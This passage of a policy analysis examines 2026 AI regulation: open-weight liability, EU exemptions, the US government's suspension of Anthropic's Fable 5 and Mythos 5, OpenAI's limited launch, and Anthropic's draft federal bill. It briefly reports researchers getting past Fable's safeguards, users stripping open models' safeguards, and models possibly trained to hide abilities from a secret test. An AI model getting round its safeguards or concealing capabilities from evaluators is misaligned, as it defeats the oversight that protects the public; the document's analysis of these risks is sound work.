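An open-weight developer can pay for harm that its own carelessness made possible, even though it can't prevent all later misuse of its model. The final SB 1047 came fairly close to imposing that kind of liability. The state could seek the largest penalties only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat. The developer was responsible only if its model had "materially enabled" the harm, and not if an ordinary person could have found the same information elsewhere. The penalty for a first violation could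 not exceed 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million if that computing cost $100 million, though a court could also award damages.

One clause might still have worked against open-weight developers. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, courts would have considered how its safety plan compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. If most of those companies were closed labs that monitored their users, an open-weight developer could have looked careless simply because it could not monitor its own.

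Approval before release is easier to reconcile with open weights, because a developer still controls its model at that point. But open models would have more difficulty passing. Suppose a closed model and an open one could both help someone make a biological weapon, but have safeguards against doing so. Officials might reasonably approve only the closed one on safety grounds, because anyone can remove the open one's safeguards. Above some level of capability, this would leave only closed models on the market.

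Anthropic's June 2026 framework has this effect. It would let an agency act against models that remain dangerous "even taking active safeguards into account", and safeguards offer little protection if users can remove them. In extreme cases the agency could also order a developer to restrict access to a model already in use, which no developer could do after releasing the model's weights. Kahn reports that Amodei said in August he wanted rules to "leave room for open-weights models", but the framework has no separate provisions for them.

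| Duty | Could an open-weight developer meet it? |
|---|---|
| Be able to shut down every copy | No |
| Be able to shut down its own copies | Yes |
| Guarantee that modified versions are safe | No |
| Test how easily others could make the model dangerous | Yes, though no test covers every modification |
| Pay for all later misuse | Only if the damage were small enough to afford |
| Pay for harm due to its own carelessness | Yes |
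| Get approval before release | Yes, if the model is safe enough without its safeguards |
| Restrict access after release | No |

### Universities

Academic models are usually far below the legal thresholds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) report that an earlier draft listed several models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. The Commission then decided these were unrepresentative of what the law should cover, because academic groups and other non-commercial developers had trained them purely for research. Their training compute was less than a thousandth of California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, though so few examples may not represent university models in general.

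The table shows what such totals would mean for a university lab with 100 chips running day and night. It uses the same chip speed and rental price as the earlier estimate for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

| Training compute | Where the threshold applies | Cost | Time on 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU guideline for a general-purpose model | $140,000 | 1 month |
| 10^25 FLOP | Strictest EU duties; Anthropic's framework | $14 million | 8 years |
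| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | $140 million | 80 years |

A national supercomputer could reach the higher totals much sooner. Even then, a university would not have the revenue or research budget to fall under Anthropic's framework or California's full set of duties. The EU has no such financial test, so a large public project is more likely to fall under its rules.

Universities have more to lose indirectly, through reduced access to open-weight models. Researchers who want to know how a model works need to examine its weights, and those who study safeguards need to try removing them. Both also need to keep an exact copy of the model so that others can repeat their experiments. A closed lab may sell access to its model without allowing any of this, and may later retire the model. If developers stopped releasing weights, researchers could keep the models they already had. But a model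 three months behind the frontier today would be 15 months behind in a year, and findings about it might no longer apply to the newest systems.

A law could reduce the damage by requiring closed labs to give qualified researchers deeper access, though the labs might influence who qualifies. Public computing would also help. SB 1047 would have started planning for a public cluster called CalCompute, partly for academic research, but a cluster is much less useful to researchers if they have no strong model to study on it.

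### Europe's exemptions for open models

The EU AI Act relaxes some duties for open models but keeps others. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of open-source general-purpose models do not have to prepare technical documents for regulators or for businesses that build on the models. Those based outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. All must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

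These exemptions end if the Commission classifies a model as posing systemic risk, which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. An open-weight developer can do the testing before release, but it may never learn of an incident on someone else's computer. A model strong enough to compete with the frontier labs' models will often exceed this threshold, so the exemptions help small open developers more than they help the labs' closest rivals.

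Whether a model is exempt depends on its licence as well as its size. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* explains that a model doesn't qualify if its licence allows only research use, or requires companies with many users to negotiate separately. A university that released a model for research only, as a precaution, could therefore lose exemptions it could have kept by allowing every use. The Act doesn't cover models used only for research before they reach the market, but the Commission counts offering a download as one way of putting a model on the market.

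The EU's rules for modified models are more generous. People who adapt a model take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the compute used to train the original, and even then they need to document only their changes. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a third of that compute would cost about $5 million on the assumptions above. Unlike SB 1047's fixed $10 million threshold, this limit rises with the original model's training compute.

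### Are open weights the main check on the large labs?

Sacks thinks the greater danger is a few companies controlling AI. In the August exchange, he wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, have also defended open models as a way to spread control. Both had a professional interest in open models, but the argument is serious. Customers can switch to an open model if a closed lab raises its prices or refuses to serve them, and the open model's developer can't later take it away.

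This works only while open models are nearly as good as closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding the first publicly available closed model to match each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A Claude model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The closed labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be larger.

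Open models are already good enough to threaten the labs' profits. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that two Chinese open models could do many of the coding tasks that had driven Anthropic's growth. They describe fears that cheap open models will turn AI into a commodity, which would be disastrous for frontier labs' margins. That threat strengthens closed labs' commercial interest in limits on open weights.

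Amodei replied that open models only partly reduce the concentration of power, because people still need computing power to train and run them. This is true of the largest models, such as Ergo, which has about 1.1 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer. But customers don't need to own the chips, because many hosting companies can offer the same open model and compete on price. One of them, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, about twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled in March. Open weights can therefore limit the labs' power, even if they do little to limit the power of the companies that own the data centres.

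The check also depends on a large company paying to train a model and then giving it away, which may not last. The House committee reports that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

### The case for limits

The strongest evidence that open models are dangerous concerns hacking. In September 2026, according to the House committee, an American frontier lab reported that a new open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks on its own. The lab rated it comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. An American lab has a commercial interest in such a warning, but other testers also found that open models were not far behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind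 on cyber*, by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, compares the hacking abilities of open and closed models.

Attackers have reportedly begun to use open-weight models. In late September and early October, an attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The case shows why a developer's power to close an account matters. However, the attacker might have succeeded with a closed model or older software, so we can't tell how much the open weights contributed.

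A delay of five to seven months can still be valuable. While only a closed lab's model has a dangerous hacking ability, software companies can use it to find and fix flaws before most criminals have anything similar. If a frontier developer released its weights immediately, software companies would lose that time. Biological weapons are a harder case, because a few months is usually too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

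### Chinese models in American companies

American companies already rely on Chinese open models. Airbnb uses them for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one model could take six months. Neither company had paid the developers anything. Airbnb runs its versions on American servers, and congressional investigators accepted that doing so greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

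The investigators worked for two House committees, whose Republican chairs published the findings on 20 November 2026. The chairs compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid billions to remove. They say a model would be harder to find than a radio mast, because a company can download, adapt and rename it, then build it into other products.

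They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive uses in critical infrastructure, but they also want more American open models, through a national open-weight programme, according to Smalley (2026), *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. They found that no American open model matched the Chinese ones on price, performance and flexibility together. Amazon released Ergo's weights 11 days later, which may help, although Ergo is still about three months behind Kimi.

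### What a national licence could stop

An American licensing requirement could stop an American company from releasing weights, but it would not directly bind a laboratory in Beijing. The best open models already come from China, so the requirement would mostly add to China's existing lead. If it applied only to American developers, companies such as Airbnb could keep using Chinese models.

Congress could also ban the use of unlicensed foreign models. Large companies and hosting services would probably comply because they have a lot to lose, and their compliance could protect American developers from Chinese competition. But criminals would ignore the ban, and officials would struggle to trace renamed copies. The EU has a similar problem. Its law covers foreign developers that offer models in Europe, but a fine has little effect on a developer with no business there.

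Other measures might do more to slow Chinese open models. The House committee reports that major Chinese developers used fake accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. If Chinese progress depends heavily on such copying, better security at the closed labs could slow it without restricting American open weights. An agreement with China could do more, because it would cover developers in both countries.

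A national licence would be most useful for a model more dangerous than anything people can already download. Blocking Ergo for its general abilities would have achieved little, because the more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for nearly four weeks. Blocking an open release of the best closed model could delay the spread of its abilities by several months. Officials could judge each open model by how much danger it adds beyond the models already available. But developers could still reach a very dangerous level in small steps, so the licence would also need an upper limit on total danger.

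## What happened when the US government began to control model releases in 2026?

No American law requires a licence to release an AI model, but in June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models and persuaded OpenAI to limit a launch. Anthropic had just asked for the government to have the power to block releases, so these events show what can happen to a lab that makes such a request.

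### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and under one of its clauses nothing in the order authorises any "mandatory governmental licensing".

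Unlike California's law, the order has no size threshold. A startup with no revenue would be covered if its model were good enough at hacking. The test is secret, so the startup couldn't check for itself whether its model qualified, although officials may share the results.

Some technology executives influenced the order before Trump signed it. According to Lawfare, he planned to sign an earlier draft in May but cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. Critics argued that the draft would slow American labs in their race with China, and some worried that a voluntary review could turn into licensing. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access. Some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and the signed order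 allowed 30.

### Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyberdefence. About a day later, Amodei published his proposal for a power to block releases. He also asked for protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

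On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use either model. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

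The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the new letter the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He found the legal basis plausible but uncertain, because using software over the internet has not traditionally counted as an export.

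The two sides disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards and make the model identify software flaws. Sacks said this could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that all eight other models the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

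Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government published neither its letter nor its evidence, so outsiders can't easily check Sacks's account. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the real motive was hostility toward Anthropic. The administration had been feuding with the company over limits on military use of Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the letter. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. But two weeks later it also asked OpenAI to limit a launch, which suggests the security concern was at least partly genuine.

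The government allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models, warn it promptly about weaknesses in the company's safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

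Nobody has published the cost to Anthropic. The company's annualised revenue was $47 billion in May, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn summarises, or about $129 million a day. If a tenth of that had depended on Fable, 19 days without it would have cost about $245 million. The true figure could be much lower, because Fable was new and customers could still use older Claude models. Annualised revenue was $65 billion by August, so the withdrawal does not seem to have done lasting damage.

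### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed and gave about 20 organisations access on 26 June, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The general launch followed on 9 July.

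| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Legal order, three days after release | Request, before release |
| Access during the restrictions | No customers until 26 June, then selected American organisations for Mythos only | About 20 approved organisations |
| Length of restrictions | 19 days | 13 days |
| Public explanation | Letter not published | Security concerns cited; criteria for approving partners unclear |

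Anthropic fared worse than OpenAI, but that doesn't prove favouritism. Anthropic's model was already on sale, and according to Sacks, the company had turned down an informal request. OpenAI received its request after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

### Is this licensing?

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October Lawfare article, Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system, meaning one that works like licensing without a law that creates it. He had made the argument in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argued that the steps together let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it, though no single step created the system. Other labs would find it hard to refuse a request after the government had forced Anthropic's models off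 the market.

The White House denies that it controls model releases. When GPT-5.6 was cleared for general release, an official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

Anthropic did face a licence requirement, though it applied to foreign users of two models and came after their release. Conner's case is weaker for OpenAI, because he infers the threat from the order of events and nobody has produced evidence of an explicit one. But OpenAI did not want the delay. Altman called it "bad news", and the company said that such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to DW. Conner's view also has support on the right. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, says its author predicted involuntary licensing when Trump signed the order.

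Two cases in one month are too few to show a settled system, and the administration has kept secret most of the details that would show whether one exists. It reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but refused to publish it. Conner's unanswered questions include which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. On 3 August a group of Democratic senators asked for the standards used to decide when a model is too dangerous, and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days (Spencer Fane). In early November the administration was still withholding information, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

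Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it or to hide their abilities. But the government could still publish who makes the decision, how long it may take and how a company can appeal. Without that information, a lab can't tell whether officials have treated it the same as its competitors.

Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. He wants Congress to make that power subject to disclosure and court review. He worries that an administration could hold back one company's model while letting a politically favoured competitor release its own.

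### The accord of 29 September

The administration next relied on the companies to check themselves. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to voluntary safety standards for "Super Intelligence", the White House's new name for AI. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

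Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House has since given the companies until 31 December 2026 to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Because the auditors will start work before those standards are due, each company may at first have a lot of say in what its auditor checks.

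For now, the accord places no duties on companies that did not sign it, including Microsoft, Amazon and every startup. It could even give them a small advantage, since only the six signatories have promised to pay for audits. But six rich companies hiring auditors by the same date could leave few available for anyone else, and large businesses might start to expect the same audits from smaller suppliers.

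The accord would pose a bigger risk to outsiders if it became law. The White House was considering binding rules based on it, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A startup could struggle to meet standards designed around six of the world's largest technology companies, unless the law exempted small developers. The accord's effect on competition depends largely on whether and how the government writes it into law, which is still undecided.

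### Does the episode fit regulatory capture?

In June 2026, Anthropic, the lab that had asked most prominently for a government power to block releases, was the first to lose its models, while its competitors kept selling theirs. This does not fit the simplest account of regulatory capture, in which a lab gets the oversight it asked for and its rivals struggle. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) accuses Anthropic of seeking rules that would burden startups, universities and open-source developers, but concedes that the June order seriously harmed the company. It concludes that working closely with a government does not necessarily earn a company exemptions. The accusation overlooks the financial thresholds in Anthropic's framework, which would exempt nearly all of those developers.

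The harm to Anthropic is only moderate evidence about its motives, because a company can seek regulatory capture and fail, especially if it has quarrelled with the people in power. The letter also differed greatly from Amodei's proposal, because it followed no public standard or agreed outside test.

In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, although it had just seen how much that power could harm it. But it asked for a transparent process set out in law, which would also protect it from another sudden letter. A purely commercial lab in its position might well have asked for the same thing. Anthropic later sought limits on executive power in its draft federal bill.

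The episode better supports the worry that official discretion favours companies with political connections. A few phone calls helped to stop the May order, and the government's maximum access period then fell by two-thirds. Few startup founders could have made those calls. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the first organisations to regain access to Mythos were large American companies and agencies that the government trusted. A small security firm outside that group had to wait while larger competitors could use the model to find software flaws.

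Good connections did not protect OpenAI from a delay, however, so they may buy milder treatment without buying an exemption.

### The missing evidence on smaller developers

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published data on how the order, the export controls or the accord had affected smaller AI developers. Measuring those effects would require comparing how much money startups raised, how many released new models and how long they waited for government reviews, before and after June. A few months of data would still show little about how many new companies enter the market, because investors and founders plan years ahead.

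The controls could indirectly hurt or help new developers. An investor might avoid a startup that officials could shut down with one letter, but customers who saw Fable disappear overnight have a reason to keep a second supplier. Partly because of the June controls, Britain's government began to study the consequences of losing access to American models. Kahn reports that it also has a £500 million fund for domestic AI, which could help new developers outside the United States.

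China, which requires review before release, offers a rough comparison. Developers there must pass a security assessment and register a public AI service before launching it, and more than 700 models had completed this process by the end of 2025, according to Lawfare. A country can therefore require review and still have many models. But the figure does not measure how many developers gave up or never applied, and many of the 700 models may come from the same large companies.

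## Did Anthropic's draft federal bill bind Anthropic?

Anthropic's draft bill would have placed new duties on the company but bound it less than the main AI safety bill already before Congress. It would also have required the government to go to court before blocking a model. Four months earlier, the Commerce Department had used a single letter to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

When Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson said it represented the company's June framework and called the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

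The main bill before Congress, Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, has three Republican and two Democratic sponsors and is in committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, called it the most promising proposal so far for governing the risks of frontier AI.

### The three texts compared

The table compares Anthropic's June framework, its draft bill and the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The column on the draft is based on Hashim and Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) and *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu.

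| | Framework (June) | Leaked draft (October) | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate a lab | Qualified evaluators without major conflicts of interest; licences are an option | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | For the largest labs, evaluators with a licence from the department |
| Who pays | Preferably the government or a common industry fund | The lab may, if the fee doesn't depend on the result | The lab hires the evaluator, under rules on conflicts of interest |
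| Can an agency set standards? | Yes, for evaluators and possibly more widely | No | Yes, for evaluators and for labs' safety plans |
| Who can block a model | Several options, including an agency or a court | A federal court, if the department asks | The commerce secretary, with court review later |
| Proof needed | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant risk | The department's own case that the risk is foreseeable and imminent | A preliminary judgement of imminent risk, then a full written finding |
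| Harm threshold | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| State laws overridden | Only laws on the same narrow functions, and only if the federal law is strong | Laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports; state orders suspending a model | Laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |

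### Blocking a dangerous model

Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model already on sale could help terrorists release a deadly virus. Under either bill, the evaluator would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could then order the lab to switch the model off, effective on receipt. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to prepare its own case and persuade a federal judge. Unless the lab withdrew the model voluntarily, people could keep using it until the judge acted.

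The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the lab, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim reports that Calvin objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge would probably consider that anyway, since the danger is the reason for the case. But listing only the harms of blocking could still change the outcome of a close case.

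Hashim concludes that the draft would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That depends partly on how much power the government has now, which is unclear because the legal basis of the June letter was uncertain.

Anthropic's framework had already listed requiring a court's approval as one way to keep an agency from abusing its power. The draft's larger change was to what the government would have to prove. Under the framework, either an evaluator's finding of significant risk or a lab's failure to get a proper evaluation could be enough to justify action. The draft required the department to prove an imminent risk separately, whatever the evaluator had found.

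Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should apply a meaningful standard. He agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards.

Mowshowitz quotes Cimino's reply at length and answers that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. He wants officials to be able to take a model down first and argue about it later. But he takes the potential for abuse seriously, and would rather have a formal procedure that a lab could quickly challenge in court than the improvised action taken in June.

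The FRONTIER Act gives officials the speed Mowshowitz wants, but Anthropic has reason to fear it. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, during which no court could lift it unless the lab challenged the law's constitutionality. The lab could ask for a hearing, but the secretary who issued the order would decide the outcome. At the $50 million a month used in earlier examples, a mistaken 45-day order would cost a lab about $75 million, while a mistaken delay under Anthropic's draft could kill people, mostly outside the company.

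The framework suggests a reasonable compromise. In an emergency, the agency could impose a temporary restriction that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. That way, officials could act immediately, and the lab would soon get a hearing before an independent judge.

Both bills also limit what other officials can do. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's own procedure. That would block another letter like June's if the government cited such a risk. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic's draft barred other agencies from suspending a model, but Cimino said the draft would not replace export controls. These accounts are hard to reconcile, because an export control took Anthropic's models off the market in June.

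### Who would check the evaluators

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that evaluators who certified themselves would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Mowshowitz adds that the evaluator a lab picked would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the lab, so picking a lenient one would also weaken any later case for blocking a model.

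Anthropic had described this problem in its June framework, where it warned against "evaluator shopping" and suggested that an agency rate evaluators and assign the best ones to labs at random. It also proposed public or pooled funding, so that no evaluator would depend on one lab for its income. The draft's self-certification is therefore hard to reconcile with the framework.

The FRONTIER Act also has labs hire their own evaluators. The main difference is that an evaluator under that act could lose its licence. It would have to show the department how it planned to test a lab's safety measures and that it was independent of the AI industry. The department would have to revoke its licence if models the evaluator had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had recommended the right fixes and the lab had ignored them.

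The FRONTIER Act is also weak here because it protects licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, even if they were careless. This might persuade more organisations to become evaluators while few exist, but it leaves the public heavily dependent on the department's supervision.

The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could have updated the rules, although Anthropic had asked for regulators to be able to update them when it endorsed SB 53. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, argued that a law overriding state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

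Fixed rules help a lab that distrusts the government, because a hostile official can't rewrite them. They also give large labs fewer chances to influence an agency's standards. But Clark, Anthropic's co-founder, had recently said that AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027. A company that expects such rapid change has a weak case for rules that only Congress can update.

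### The harm threshold

Some critics thought the draft's harm threshold was too high. Huxiu observed that no publicly disclosed AI accident would have met it. The power could still be useful, because the threshold concerns what a model might do rather than what it has already done, but proving that an unprecedented disaster is imminent would be difficult.

Cimino replied that Anthropic had taken the threshold directly from California law, though he agreed it was probably time to reconsider it. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, so Anthropic's draft was no weaker than that bill on this point. Mowshowitz considered the California figures an old political compromise and argued that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had since strengthened the case for lower ones.

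The bills differ more in the dangers they cover. Anthropic's draft would have allowed a block only for biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

### Overriding state laws

Both bills would override much the same state laws, and both leave child-safety laws alone. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the FRONTIER Act would override. In return, the act would let state attorneys general receive labs' reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

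Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft would have gone further by also stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make court orders against frontier models harder to get than under existing law.

Cimino, who had promised to revise this language, said the draft preserved whistleblower laws and the right to sue under state liability law, and resolved any ambiguity in the states' favour. The revision would make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. That would help, but Cimino's reply did not fully answer Calvin, because regulating whether a lab can shut down a model is different from ordering it to do so.

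The draft also seems to fail Anthropic's own test. In its framework, Anthropic said that Congress should override state law only with a federal system at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. The draft was weaker than that because it lacked standards for evaluators. Mowshowitz made a similar objection to Cimino's claim that Anthropic would accept federal preemption only in exchange for a very strong federal standard.

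### Where the draft was stricter

Hashim credited the draft with meaningful improvements over the FRONTIER Act, including good rules on companies' security and ways to deal with models that escape containment and with AI systems that automate AI research. Anthropic would have had to follow these rules too, and the security duties could have been expensive.

The draft's lower compute threshold would also have covered more models. The FRONTIER Act applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, which leaves out most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. The secretary could not use an emergency order against those models, however dangerous they were. Officials could raise the FRONTIER Act's threshold but not lower it.

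The draft would also have required outside evaluation, which California's SB 53 does not. It would therefore have made Anthropic do more than the state requires, but it would have limited what officials could do if the company did that work badly.

### Amodei's statement

On 7 December, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked Anthropic to put its framework into legislative language. He had not read the text. He said the team had gone beyond its task by turning ideas into a complete document, and that the document's language on overriding state law was too broad. He added that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed and that he would join its lobbying in person (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*).

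This makes it less likely that Amodei personally chose the weaker terms. It is harder to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October, which presented the draft as company policy. Congressional offices would reasonably have seen the draft that way too. If Anthropic's lobbyists can circulate a bill on the company's most important political issue without its chief executive reading it, his essays are an unreliable guide to what the company asks for in private.

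According to EconoTimes, the wording mistake Amodei admitted concerned state laws. It is unclear whether he also thinks the draft made models too hard to block or evaluators too easy to choose. A revised draft would show this better than another statement, and critics could compare it with Amodei's legislative principles of November 2026.

### Fear of the government, profit or compromise

Hashim thought Anthropic had clearly written the draft to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" targeted it. This is the most convincing explanation for the rules on blocking models, since a judge who owed the Commerce Department no deference would be good protection against another letter like the one in June.

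But fear of the White House does not explain why Anthropic would limit what state courts can do. It might explain why Anthropic didn't want the administration to license evaluators, since officials could pick ones hostile to the company, but the draft could have left officials little discretion by setting strict qualifications in the law itself.

A wish to protect profits explains those parts better. Lenient evaluators and slow court cases would reduce the chance that Anthropic had to delay a model. Hashim also expected stronger state laws soon, so a mild federal law could have saved the company from stricter rules. Mowshowitz thought the blocking rules looked like a choice to put business interests first. The draft's security rules and lower compute threshold count somewhat against this explanation, because a company that cared only about avoiding costs would have little reason to add them.

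Cimino's explanation was largely political. Some members of Congress are reluctant to pass an AI law unless it also limits state or federal regulation, so a bill that overrode no state laws might fail. That is a plausible reason to override some state laws, but it is less persuasive as a defence of the whole draft, because the stricter FRONTIER Act already had Republican sponsors. That bill had not passed either, so Anthropic might have believed that Congress would accept only something milder. But when a company opens negotiations with a weak proposal, its allies have a harder time getting a strong one.

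The evidence doesn't point to a single motive, and different people at Anthropic may have had different ones. Fear that the government would act arbitrarily probably shaped the blocking rules, and the need for votes probably shaped the rules on state law. A wish for lighter regulation best explains the evaluator rules, though they could also be the result of careless drafting.

### Would the draft have kept out rivals?

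Huxiu interpreted the draft differently, arguing that established companies could adapt to the rules most cheaply, while newcomers would have to pay an absurdly high price to enter the market. But in the same article, Huxiu estimated that only about five companies currently exceed the framework's size thresholds.

Anthropic's draft would have kept evaluations cheap and set a high bar for blocking releases. Those terms would have helped OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic, as well as any new competitor that crossed the size thresholds. A lab seeking a barrier to entry would instead have wanted costly evaluations and broad powers to delay releases.

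The lower compute threshold is the best remaining evidence for the charge of exclusion. If the draft kept the framework's thresholds, it could have covered a medium-sized company with $600 million in AI revenue and a model trained on 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which the FRONTIER Act would not cover. The security rules could be a real burden for such a company.

The FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on larger companies. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed evaluator. The bill would therefore bind Anthropic more tightly than Anthropic's own draft, while requiring less of most of its smaller competitors. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the bill would spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape.

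## Would a legal limit on the pace of AI development lock in the leaders?

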